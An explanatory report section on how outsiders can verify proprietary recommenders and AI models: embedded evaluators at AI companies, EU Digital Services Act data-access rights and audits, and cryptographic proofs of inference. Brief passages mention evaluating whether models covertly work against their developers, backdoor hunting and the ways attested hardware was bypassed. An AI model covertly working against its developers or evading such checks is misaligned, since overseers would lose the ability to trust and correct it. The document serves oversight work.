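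### The Christchurch Call pilot

Governments and companies have planned to use this general kind of privacy technology on recommenders. Knott and colleagues wanted to know whether recommenders move people towards terrorist and violent extremist content. They concluded that companies' internal methods were the best way to find out, and used their year of talks to look for a company that would apply those methods to a question set by outsiders.

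The governments of the United States and New Zealand announced a pilot with Twitter and Microsoft at a 2022 summit of the Christchurch Call, an international initiative against terrorist and violent extremist content online. The pilot would test software from OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy-enhancing technologies. When Knott and colleagues published their account that November, the partners had no findings about any recommender. Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter was announced just as the account went to press.

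The account is therefore evidence of how hard such access is to negotiate, but not of whether the question can be answered with the software. Knott and colleagues did not expect software to be enough. Companies had sent mostly lawyers and policy staff to the talks, although the questions were about technical systems. The group wanted to start speaking to engineers immediately, under confidentiality agreements if necessary. They also expected the software to need new functions as the companies' systems changed. Outsiders can run only the remote queries that somebody has thought to support, whereas an engineer may mention a fault that no outsider would have asked about.

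### Inspectors inside AI companies

In the autumn of 2026 two AI developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, began letting outside evaluators work on their premises. The evaluators study dangerous behaviour in language models rather than offers in an app, but they face the same difficulty as a reader of the offer study, because the company knows far more than it will publish. Anthropic states in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it aims to close that gap.

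Anthropic gave access to six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. They have company laptops, office space and internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. The company compares their role to that of the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes but can require redactions in categories set in advance. Its examples include customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures, as quoted by Сизов (2026) in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. However, Anthropic decides what falls into these categories, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

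A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four "embedded assessors": Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Two of them published detailed terms, Apollo in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
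|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour |
| Team and duration | Six people, with a commitment to ongoing access | Six people for four months | Six weeks, starting in early December 2026 |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessment staff | Selected models, training records and monitoring data; pre-approved employees | A handful of models, selected tests and transcripts; OpenAI decides on further requests |
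| What the company can redact | Information in predefined categories | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the evaluator can't publish | Redacted information | Anything learned only from employees, unless OpenAI formally confirms it | Results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. Under one of its other two agreements, METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) and can set its own priorities within that run. Under the other, Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work.

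OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says it does not have it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more people.

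### What inspectors have found so far

The OpenAI pilots had barely begun by early December 2026, so outsiders can judge only their terms. METR has a longer record at Anthropic. In a 2025 review, METR used existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Existing documents are especially useful because they were not written for the reviewer.

METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report arguing that the company's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", and that the survey was too small and too coarse to show much even without this error. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence, but said that the report did not adequately support it. A reader who saw only the survey's totals could not have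 found the miscounted answer.

METR disagreed with Anthropic again in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed an early warning threshold Anthropic had set for itself.

A larger investigation, published the same day, shows how much of an inspector's evidence can stay hidden. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that the company was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, but would not have been surprised if the figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration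 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public from this assessment, while the categories it announced in October were much narrower.

METR could publish its main conclusions freely, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. When a committee of the British Parliament wanted to know more, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, declined to supply the unredacted report. He accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Readers therefore had to trust METR's account of Anthropic's pace of progress instead of Anthropic's own.

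### Can an auditor chosen by the company be independent?

Some critics would not trust METR's account. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it is too close to the company, has too few staff and has only the authority that Anthropic can revoke. The evidence of closeness comes from METR's own disclosures that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a building shared with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

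METR took no money from Anthropic for the November assessment, only free use of its models, and Transluce is accepting none from OpenAI, which will supply computing, equipment and desks. But OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team, and any evaluator that wants to return has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. It is somewhat reassuring that Anthropic gave METR deeper access five months after the critical review in May, but that is one company on one occasion, and METR had agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion.

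Independence matters more for an inspector than for a reviewer who only checks whether a paper's numbers match. Pérignon thinks it natural for authors who want a certificate before submission to pay for it themselves. This seems fairly harmless, because a second reviewer could repeat the comparison. An inspector has to decide where to look and how much weight to give each finding, so a friendly one could mislead readers without writing anything false. For compulsory checks, Pérignon suggests that journals and research funders share the cost. A common fund like that would suit inspections too, particularly if it also chose the inspector. Anthropic has said it will publish a proposal by December 15, 2026, on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

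The company's control over what the auditor checks may do more damage than its paying for the audit. The offer study's firm could hire an impeccable auditor, ask it to check only the final script, and truthfully announce that the study had passed an audit. Transluce's answer is to publish what it asked to see, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This helps with requests made during the work, but not if the agreed scope left out the main question from the start. Von Arx argues that inspectors need to interview employees, partly because employees point out what the inspectors have missed. The misunderstanding over network data in the Meta election study supports this.

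A company can also stop cooperating. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee will also receive Transluce's unredacted findings, but it belongs to the same organisation. No outsider can force either developer to continue under these agreements, whereas EU law requires the largest platforms to undergo audits. A contract can still discourage withdrawal by allowing the auditor to publish its unfinished work and say who ended the audit.

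In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who has worked on METR's investigations, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Outsiders would still have to trust that the evaluator was not lying, but they could judge its reasoning and would soon notice if it was too friendly to the company. Anthropic's redactions kept METR's November assessment from meeting this standard. An audit of the offer study should meet it more easily, because the crucial evidence is mostly head counts and dates, which reveal nothing about how the firm ranks offers.

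The third party also needs expertise. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI platform Hugging Face, has warned that an evaluator who tests a model on its own may miss the effect of the software around it. In a recommender, that software includes the ranking weights and filters, so an auditor who tested only the prediction model could approve a system that ranks offers quite differently from the model alone.

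An audit is informative if the auditor could have reached a conclusion unfavorable to the company and the public would have heard about it. The auditor must therefore be able to choose which records to examine, access the raw data, and publish without needing permission. The parties must agree to these terms before anyone knows the result.

### A brief for the offer study's auditor

The firm and its university partners could give their auditor the following instructions.

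1. Answer three questions. Do the firm's raw records yield 10,000 and 10,600 acceptances? Did the treated group get the recommender that the paper describes, for the whole experiment? Does the effect appear again among new users?
2. Start from the log that the app's servers wrote when they assigned people to groups. Follow the number of people in each group through every step to the published 100,000. For each exclusion, record the rule, the date, the person who proposed it and how many people it removed from each group.
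3. Test the study file against a source that the analysts did not prepare. Draw 100 treated users at random from the servers' activity logs and look for them in the file. If the firm removed 6,000 of 106,000 people, the chance of finding all 100 is (100,000/106,000)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.3%.
4. Build the study file again from the raw events with new code, then run the firm's script on both versions. Publish the acceptance rates before and after exclusions.
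5. Draw 300 offers at random from those that treated users saw. For each, find the version and the production configuration in use at that moment, run that version on the logged inputs, and compare the results. If all 300 match, conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of offers came from some other system, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is just under 5%.
6. Run a new experiment. Randomly assign 40,000 new users to the app as it was before, 40,000 to the recommender and 40,000 to a plain list of best-selling offers. Keep the assignment list outside the firm until the test is over.
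7. Interview any engineer who worked on the original experiment, without a manager in the room. Ask each of them what went wrong while it was running.
8. Give the firm 14 days to request the removal of code, ranking weights, model parameters and personal data, and of nothing else. State in the report how many passages the firm removed, whether any conclusion depends on them, and which requests for access it refused. If the firm ends the audit early, publish the work done so far.
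9. Take the fee from a research funder that has chosen the auditor and received the full amount from the firm in advance. Disclose any financial or personal ties to the firm.

The auditor can carry out the fifth instruction only if the firm kept its old models and detailed logs, including any random numbers the recommender used. It would be safer to appoint the auditor before the experiment begins, so that it can store copies during the experiment. The sixth instruction uses the group size calculated earlier for an outside test, but it costs the firm much less because the firm's customers already use the app.

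A firm that forged its server logs before the auditor arrived could pass most of these checks. Faking the new experiment would be much harder, because the auditor would hold the assignment list and could count acceptances in the shops' own sales records.

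## Using legal rights to data and audits in the European Union

The firm in the offer study can refuse an audit, but the largest online services in the European Union cannot. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, requires them to pay for a yearly audit and give data to outside researchers. These duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10% of its population. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, decides which services qualify. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, names Meta, X, Google, TikTok, Temu and Booking.com among the companies on the Commission's list, to which ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox were added in August 2026. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, ChatGPT counts as a search engine and the duties apply to its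 search function.

### What the Act gives to whom

| Article | Who can use it | What they get | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | Anyone | A plain-language account of the main parameters behind recommendations and the reasons for their relative importance | Exact ranking weights, code and data |
| 37 | Auditors, whose reports the public can read | A yearly check of whether the service meets its duties under the Act | The evidence behind the auditor's opinion |
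| 40(3) | Regulators | An explanation of the recommender's design and logic | Any right for the public to see that explanation |
| 40(4) | Vetted researchers | Non-public data for research on systemic risks | Research on other subjects |
| 40(12) | Researchers with or without an institution | Data that is publicly accessible on the service, also for research on systemic risks | Anything the public cannot see |

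Systemic risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and minors.

Under Article 27, a platform must name the most significant criteria behind its recommendations and give the reasons for their relative importance. For example, it has to explain why replies matter more than likes, but it doesn't have to state exactly how much more. Someone with access to the code can check whether the description is complete. Bekavac and Mayer found that X's 2025 code contained extra routes into people's feeds for "evergreen" posts, all switched off by default. They argue that if X had switched them on, its method of selecting those posts would plausibly be a main parameter that it had to describe.

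Article 38 also helps outside testers by requiring very large platforms to offer at least one version of their recommender that does not profile the user. Gauthier and colleagues could run their experiment on X only because the company happened to offer a second feed. In the EU, a very large platform may not remove its only non-profiling version.

### How a request for non-public data works

Article 40(4) is the most useful provision for verifying a company's results because it can provide access to individual-level data. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* sets out the procedure. This delegated act (a set of detailed rules under the main law) entered into force on October 29, 2025.

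Applicants must belong to a research organisation, declare that they are independent of commercial interests relevant to the project, disclose their funding and promise to publish their results free of charge. They must describe the data they want and show that both the data and the period covered are necessary and proportionate to the research. If they could get the data elsewhere, they must explain why that source isn't good enough. They must also identify risks to privacy, security and confidentiality and say how they will reduce them. Each platform must publish a catalogue of its data, but applicants may ask for data that are not in it.

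The regulator (Digital Services Coordinator) in the country where the platform has its EU base makes the decision. Researchers can apply through their own country's coordinator, but it gives only an initial opinion. Ireland's regulator therefore handles much of the work, since it was responsible for 15 of the 25 very large services in 2025, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey Report* (2025). The coordinator making the decision has 80 working days to send the platform a "reasoned request" for the data or tell the applicants why it won't, though it can extend that deadline if it gives reasons.

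The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, on one of two grounds. It can say that it does not have the data, and the coordinator then considers whether the evidence supports this and whether the lack of data is permanent. Or it can say that access would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, particularly trade secrets. The coordinator then weighs how likely and how severe the harm would be, and whether the planned safeguards already prevent it. The Commission states that commercial considerations do not automatically justify refusal, though they can justify stricter conditions. A regulator can therefore reject a company's trade secrecy claim, whereas in most studies of proprietary recommenders the company alone decides whether trade secrecy justifies withholding something.

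A platform that disagrees with the coordinator can ask for mediation at its own expense, but the coordinator need not take part. It can also go to court. A contested request could take a long time even without a lawsuit:

- 80 working days for the first decision, or 16 weeks
- 15 days for the platform's objection and 15 for the coordinator's answer, or about 4 weeks
- 5 working days to request mediation, 20 to begin it and 40 to complete it, or 13 weeks

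The total is about 33 weeks, or nearly eight months.

The coordinator also decides how the researchers will access the data. The platform may send them a copy, or they may have to analyse the records in a secure environment run by the platform or a third party, without taking them away. The platform must supply the documents needed to understand the data, such as codebooks, changelogs and descriptions of the system's architecture, but it can propose a substitute for a document that would expose a serious vulnerability. The changelogs could prevent disputes like the one over Meta's emergency changes.

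### From a gap in the code to a request

Bekavac and Mayer listed material that a vetted researcher could request for several of the gaps they found in X's code. One gap concerns the paid blue checkmark, whose effect on ranking now depends on a model that X has not released. A researcher might want to know whether buying a checkmark gave political posts more reach before an election in an EU country. This question relates to a systemic risk because the extra reach could affect the election, so the researcher could request four items.

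| Item | What it would show | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Results of any A/B tests (experiments comparing two versions) in which X changed how ranking treats the checkmark, with dates and group sizes | The checkmark's effect, measured by random assignment | X may never have run such a test |
| A random sample of political posts that the system considered for EU users, with each post's score, the author's checkmark status, the model's other inputs and whether the post appeared | Whether otherwise similar posts did better with a checkmark | The records contain personal data, so the coordinator may require a secure environment |
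| Production values and change history of every setting that depends on a checkmark or a paid subscription | Whether X also boosted subscribers outside the model | X may claim trade secrecy |
| Scores for the same posts with the checkmark switched on and then off | How the model itself treats the checkmark | X would have to produce new data |

The delegated act supports the first two items fairly directly. Its examples of data that researchers can request include the results of A/B tests and the data used to personalise recommendations. The fourth item, which Bekavac and Mayer propose, would give the clearest answer. But the act mentions that data might not be supplied because they do not exist, so the researcher should design a study that still works if X refuses this item.

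The application must also justify the amount of data. Suppose 10% of the posts considered from authors without a checkmark reach the feed, and the researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 11% for authors who have one. The number of posts needed in each group is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.11 × 0.89) / 0.01² ≈ 14,700

A researcher can therefore easily defend a request for 30,000 posts, but not one for every post in the country. The researcher would need more than 30,000 if many of the posts came from the same authors. The researcher also needs a reason for the dates requested. X published a rewritten system in January 2026, so records from the last months of 2025 would best match the code that Bekavac and Mayer read, if X has kept them.

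### Requests so far

Coordinators had received 49 applications by May 19, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most sought data from social media platforms, on subjects such as illegal content, advertising and AI features. The Commission did not say how many applications the coordinators had approved or refused. Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that, according to a Commission official, no researcher had yet obtained any data. This route had therefore produced no research findings nearly seven months after it opened. Coordinators must publish an overview of each request they send to a platform, so anyone can look for later approvals on the Commission's data access portal. The delegated act does not require them to publish an overview of refusals.

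One refusal is public because the applicants described it. In *If at first you don’t succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) explain that their team applied for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on October 28, 2025, the day the portal opened, and the Irish regulator refused on February 19, 2026. It found that the application failed on five of seven points. The team had not sufficiently justified the data and time frames, shown that it could keep the data secure, explained what it would publish without compromising privacy, or demonstrated its independence from commercial interests. It had also not proved that its members were university researchers, because it had submitted documents in a language that was not an official language of the Irish authority.

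Two of the three researchers had taken part in a pilot on this procedure, so others are likely to struggle too. Goanta and Iamnitchi blame themselves more than the regulator. They applied before the authorities had published much guidance, and they treated the application like a grant proposal when it was a legal procedure under Irish law. They advise future applicants to involve their university's lawyers and its data protection and security officers from the start. The refusal doesn't show whether TikTok would have cooperated, since the regulator never sent the company a request.

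### The fine on X

The Commission has already enforced researchers' right to public data, which has applied since 2023. On December 5, 2025, it fined X €120 million for a misleading checkmark design, an inadequate advertising archive and obstacles to researchers' access. Marsh and Seiling (2026) report in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* that the obstacles to access accounted for €40 million of the fine.

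X had no process for assessing applications and approved nobody during the first five months of the duty. In May 2024 it accepted only 4.7% of applicants. It told the Commission that only three employees worked on requests, all part-time. X also rejected researchers because they were outside the EU, although the law requires only that their work help people understand risks in the EU. Its terms of service prohibited scraping, the automated copying of public pages. The Commission concluded that X could not impose that ban on eligible researchers, which removes one legal obstacle to testing a live system from outside.

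In July 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan to correct these failures. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X will give eligible researchers free access, process applications faster and stop prohibiting them from scraping public data. X has until mid-January 2027 to make these changes and must then submit an independent audit. The Board for Digital Services, which advises the Commission, had judged the plan insufficient, partly because of weaknesses in the proposed audit. The Commission clarified several points but still approved the plan.

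X is contesting the fine. *X challenges €120m Digital Services Act fine at EU court* (Brandstätter and Crofts, 2026) reports three cases before the EU's General Court, brought by Elon Musk, X.AI Holdings and two other X companies. *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (EU General Court, 2026) summarises the X.AI case. Most of the arguments it lists concern who is liable and how the Commission conducted the proceedings, but X.AI also argues that the Commission read obligations into Article 40(12) that the article does not contain. If the court agrees, researchers could lose some of the protection for scraping and free access.

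In September 2026 the United States asked to intervene on X's side in two of the cases. The US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) accuses the Commission of regulatory overreach against American companies. The EU replied that it was ready to defend the fine, according to BNN Bloomberg's *EU says 'ready to defend' X fine* (2026).

### Public data can be incomplete

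Like X, TikTok and Meta are under scrutiny. SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) reports preliminary findings that both companies' procedures often left researchers with partial or unreliable data.

*What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) describes a test of how much is missing from platforms' official research tools. During the 2024 US and 2025 German elections, researchers used scripted accounts to record every post, with its accompanying data, that Instagram's Explore page and TikTok's For You feed delivered. They then searched for the same posts in the companies' research tools. On Instagram, the minimum follower count alone excluded 49.35% of the posts the accounts had received. On TikTok, between 17.7% and 23.3% of posts became unavailable within weeks, and the rate was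 roughly double for political content.

Such losses can bias a study. Suppose a feed contained 900 non-political posts and 100 political ones, and 20% of the non-political posts and 40% of the political ones later disappeared. The research tool would return 720 non-political posts and 60 political ones, so a researcher would conclude that 7.7% of the feed was political when the true figure was 10%.

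The tools also omit much of the information attached to each post. TikTok sends 186 data fields to a user's browser but gives researchers 32, and Instagram sends 236 but gives researchers 100. The missing fields include moderation labels and signs that the platform has lowered a post's ranking, which are among the most useful for studying a recommender. X promises "appropriate volumes of data" in its plan but doesn't define them, so its data could have the same gaps.

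### What the yearly audits are worth

Under Article 37, the platform chooses and pays its auditor. The auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative, and if it could not assess something, it must explain why. Those explanations are a good place to start for a reader interested in recommenders, since they may reveal that the auditor lacked the necessary data. The 2026 reports are now public, but *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes them as long, legalistic and hard to understand. Tech Policy Press has built a library that lets people search the reports with an AI assistant.

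Bekavac and Palmieri write that auditors have mostly limited themselves to procedural checks. They add that X received the only critical report of the first round and then switched auditors. X may have had other reasons for switching, but auditors have little incentive to be strict when the companies they audit can replace them.

Bekavac and Mayer cite an earlier warning by Meßmer and Degeling that such audits could amount to "audit-washing", lending a company credibility without testing much. Meßmer and Degeling blamed a lack of concrete methods. This partly excuses the auditors, because no accountancy firm can say whether a feed harms elections until someone has decided what to measure and how large an effect would count as harm.

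The lack of an agreed method is a weaker excuse when a duty is easier to test. To check X's compliance with Article 27, a procedural auditor would confirm that X had published a list of main parameters. A more demanding auditor would check whether the evergreen channels were on in the production configuration and whether the list mentioned them. For the coming audit of X's data access, Bekavac and Palmieri suggest comparing what the research tool returns with what users see, as in the Instagram and TikTok test.

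An audit covers a company's duties under the Act, which do not include the accuracy of its scientific papers, so even a rigorous audit would not verify the company's published research.

### What the rights do not cover

Article 40 applies to the offer study's firm only if its app reaches about 45 million people in the EU. Even then, the Act gives nobody a general right to reproduce a company's study, and a 0.6-point rise in accepted offers is not a systemic risk. If researchers suspected that the recommender was steering children towards gambling, they could request its test results, which might include the records of the published experiment. They could then recount the 10,600 acceptances, but only because the same records served their research on children.

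The limit to risks in the EU would also make it harder to recheck the Meta election study, whose participants were all American. In the X case, however, the Commission accepted that research on public data may include other countries where this helps explain risks in the EU. A comparison of American and European elections might therefore qualify.

It is uncertain whether researchers can obtain source code. Bekavac and Mayer point out that Article 40(4) neither mentions nor excludes it. The Act does not define "data", and Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms exploit this by treating the word as if it meant ready-made, aggregated and anonymised datasets. The delegated act contradicts that narrow reading, since its examples of data include individual-level histories of what people saw and did. The examples do not include ranking code, so a researcher who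 needs only a few settings would be wise to request those instead of the code.

Studies based on this access will also be hard to check. Goanta and Iamnitchi expect that researchers will be unable to share the data outside their team, even with a journal's reviewers. A second team could use the published overview to request the same records, but would have to repeat the whole procedure.

The United States has no comparable federal right. In the United Kingdom, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets the government create one through regulations. Boutopoulou was still calling for better access in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (September 2026), after X ended free academic access to its data and Meta closed CrowdTangle. American and British researchers can use the EU's right to public data if they study risks in the EU, and the delegated act also allows platforms to send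 non-public personal data outside the EU with suitable safeguards.

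## Proving facts about a hidden model by cryptography

Even with published code or legal access to a company's records, outsiders can't be sure which program produced a given result. Similarly, according to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), users of AI chatbots can't check whether an answer came from the advertised model or from a cheaper one that a routing service substituted.

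Cryptography offers three partial remedies. In increasing order of strength, they are commitments, attested hardware and zero-knowledge proofs.

### Commitments

In a cryptographic commitment, a company publishes a fingerprint of a file in advance. To make the fingerprint, the company runs its model parameters through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string, typically 64 characters long. Changing one parameter produces a completely different string, and nobody has a practical way to construct a second file with the same string. If the firm in the offer study had published its recommender's fingerprint on the first day of the experiment, an auditor could hash the stored file a year later and confirm that it had not changed.

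The firm should add a long random number to the file before hashing it, or outsiders may be able to guess the contents. Suppose the file held only the ranking weight of a reply, a whole number from 1 to 100. A competitor could hash all 100 possibilities and see which one matched.

A commitment does not show that the firm used the model. It could publish the fingerprint of one recommender and run another.

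### Attested hardware

Some chips can report which program they are running. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) explains how companies use them for chatbots. The program runs in a protected part of the machine, and the hardware signs a certificate containing the program's fingerprint. Anyone can compare this fingerprint with that of the public source code, and public logs of the certificates show what ran on a given day. A company with secret ranking code could publish only the fingerprint and let an auditor read the code.

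The protection slows the computer very little. In simulations for *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025), a system that combined attested chips with occasional zero-knowledge proofs kept 99% of normal throughput and added $0.07 to the cost of a query. But users have to trust the chip maker. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that NVIDIA does not claim to protect its H100 chip against sophisticated physical attacks. This is a serious gap when verifying a recommender, because the company being examined usually controls the machines.

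Miller describes two failures from November 2026. The provider Phala had left a server in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At NEAR AI, an attacker exploited flaws in the software inside the protected area, which no certificate could have prevented. Miller advises auditors to look for anything the operator can change without altering the certificate. In a recommender, the production configuration is the obvious place to look, because a fingerprint of the program alone does not cover ranking weights loaded from elsewhere.

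### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it. For a model, the public part consists of a commitment C, an input F and an output O, and the secret part is the set of parameters w. The company proves this statement:

some parameters w have the commitment C, and the model with parameters w turns F into O

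To make the proof, software rewrites the calculation as equations. Take the earlier post with a 0.10 chance of a like and a 0.01 chance of a reply, where a reply counts 27 times as much as a like. In thousandths, the score is 1 × 100 + 27 × 10 = 370, so the equation is

score − w₁ × 100 − w₂ × 10 = 0

The company can prove that its committed weights satisfy this equation for a score of 370 without revealing that they are 1 and 27. A neural network needs a very large number of such equations. The software combines them into polynomials, which the verifier tests at random points. A false number anywhere would almost certainly make the test fail.

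The equations use whole numbers, so the software has to round the model's decimals. The rounding matters little in practice. When Chen, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues converted three image-recognition models in *ZKML* (2024), accuracy changed by at most 0.01 percentage points.

### Verifying one ranking step by step

Soon after Twitter released its ranking code without the model parameters, *Empowering Users to Verify Twitter's Algorithmic Integrity with zkml* (Kang, Gan and colleagues, April 2023) described how the company could prove that it had scored a post with a particular model.

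1. Twitter publishes a commitment to the parameters of its ranking model, whose design is already public.
2. It runs the model on the data for one user and one post, which gives the probability of each reaction.
3. It generates a proof that the committed parameters turn those data into those probabilities.
4. It sends the user the commitment, the data, the probabilities and the proof, and keeps the parameters secret.
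5. The user compares the commitment with the published one and checks the proof, which takes 8.4 milliseconds on a laptop.

The user can then calculate the post's score if the ranking weights are public. Otherwise Twitter could include that calculation in the proof and keep the weights secret too.

A user who suspects that Twitter is suppressing a post could request proofs of the scores for that post and those in the feed. If the missing post had the highest score, something other than the ranking model kept it out. The cause might be a legitimate filter or a candidate search that missed the post. Kang and colleagues' proofs covered only the ranking model, and they left the other components to other cryptographic tools.

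Chen and colleagues measured what such proofs cost. For Twitter, they could test only the published design, not the live model.

| Model | Parameters | Time to prove one output | Time to check the proof | Size of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's DLRM recommender | 0.76 million | 34 seconds | 0.01 seconds | 19 kB |
| Twitter's ranking model | 48 million | 359 seconds | 0.02 seconds | 7 kB |
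| A reduced version of the language model GPT-2 | 81 million | 3,652 seconds | 19 seconds | 28 kB |

The two recommenders ran on a cloud machine with 32 virtual processor cores, and GPT-2 needed a larger one. The smaller machine would take about 50 hours to prove the scores of 500 candidate posts for a single visit to the feed, at 359 seconds each.

### Audits that reveal neither data nor model

A proof about one post does not show how the company trained the model. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) uses a system called ZKAudit to extend the method to training.

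The company first commits to every training record. It then trains the model on them in a random order it can't choose, because a dishonest trainer could use the order to plant hidden behaviour. It proves that it did each training step correctly and publishes a commitment to the final parameters. An auditor can then propose any calculation on the data and the model. If the company agrees, it publishes the answer with a proof that it used the committed data and parameters.

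The team tested ZKAudit on a film recommender trained on about 900,000 ratings from 6,040 users. One audit checked whether the system ranked a film lower than the model implied. To find the film's proper place, the company scores a random sample of other films and proves those scores. The sample size depends on the margin of error e:

n = ln(2/0.10) / (2e²)

This gives 600 samples for a margin of 5 percentage points and 14,979 for a margin of 1 point, both with 90% confidence. The team used these sample sizes, and the proofs cost $0.42 and $10.59, respectively.

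Finding out how recommendations would change if the company trained the model differently costs far more. The company has to train it twice and prove both runs, which Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimated would cost $8,456. At the $1.286 an hour they assumed for a rented machine, that is about 6,600 hours, or nine months on one machine. They compare this with the average cost of a financial audit of a large American company, $13 million. The comparison understates what their method would cost a large company, because their recommender had only about a million parameters and a large company's has many more.

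### Larger models and a recommender's volume

Proofs for much larger models improved quickly in 2025 and 2026. Chen, Tang and Kang wrote in *ZKTorch* (July 2025) that general-purpose methods could take hundreds of hours to prove a single output of a language model with 7 billion parameters. A specialised system, zkLLM, needed 388 seconds for a model of that size, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (February 2026) still described zero-knowledge proofs as infeasible for large models.

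That description is now out of date. In August the company Attestable reported proving the output of a 31-billion-parameter model at 53 tokens (words or parts of words) per second on one H100 chip, though noze noted that outsiders could not rerun the test. In November Anthropic released FlashProve, which proves the output of the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick at 110 tokens per second on one H100, according to Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*. The prototype is open source. Proving an output still takes 70 to 95 times as much computing as producing it, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

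FlashProve is for language models, and the ratio may differ for a recommender. If it were similar, a platform would need at least 70 times the computing it now uses for ranking to prove every ranking, and no large platform is likely to buy that much. Proving a single experiment is more realistic. If the firm in the offer study spent $1,000 on computing to rank its offers, proving all the rankings would cost $70,000 to $95,000.

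Proving a random sample of visits costs much less than proving them all, even with the 2024 software. Suppose the 100,000 treated users opened the app once a day for 30 days, and the recommender scored 20 offers each time with a model like Twitter's. At 359 seconds per score and $2 an hour for the machine, proving every visit would cost about $12 million, and proving 300 random visits would cost about $1,200. If all 300 proofs were valid and matched what users saw, they would support the same conclusion as the auditor's check of 300 offers, that some other system was responsible for fewer than 1%.

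*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) similarly recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for audits on request, and sampling or attested hardware for systems that handle a constant stream of requests. Other proofs are faster but give weaker guarantees. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* commits to all of a model's intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds, then opens only a few of them for checking. It discloses the opened values and relies on an assumption about how models behave as well as on cryptography.

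At least one recommender, on the small news site Rekt News, has used proofs of this kind. Giza, which built the system, says the site can prove that each recommendation came from its published algorithm, and that readers' browsers can check the proof. This is not evidence that a large platform could do the same with a secret model.

### What a proof leaves open

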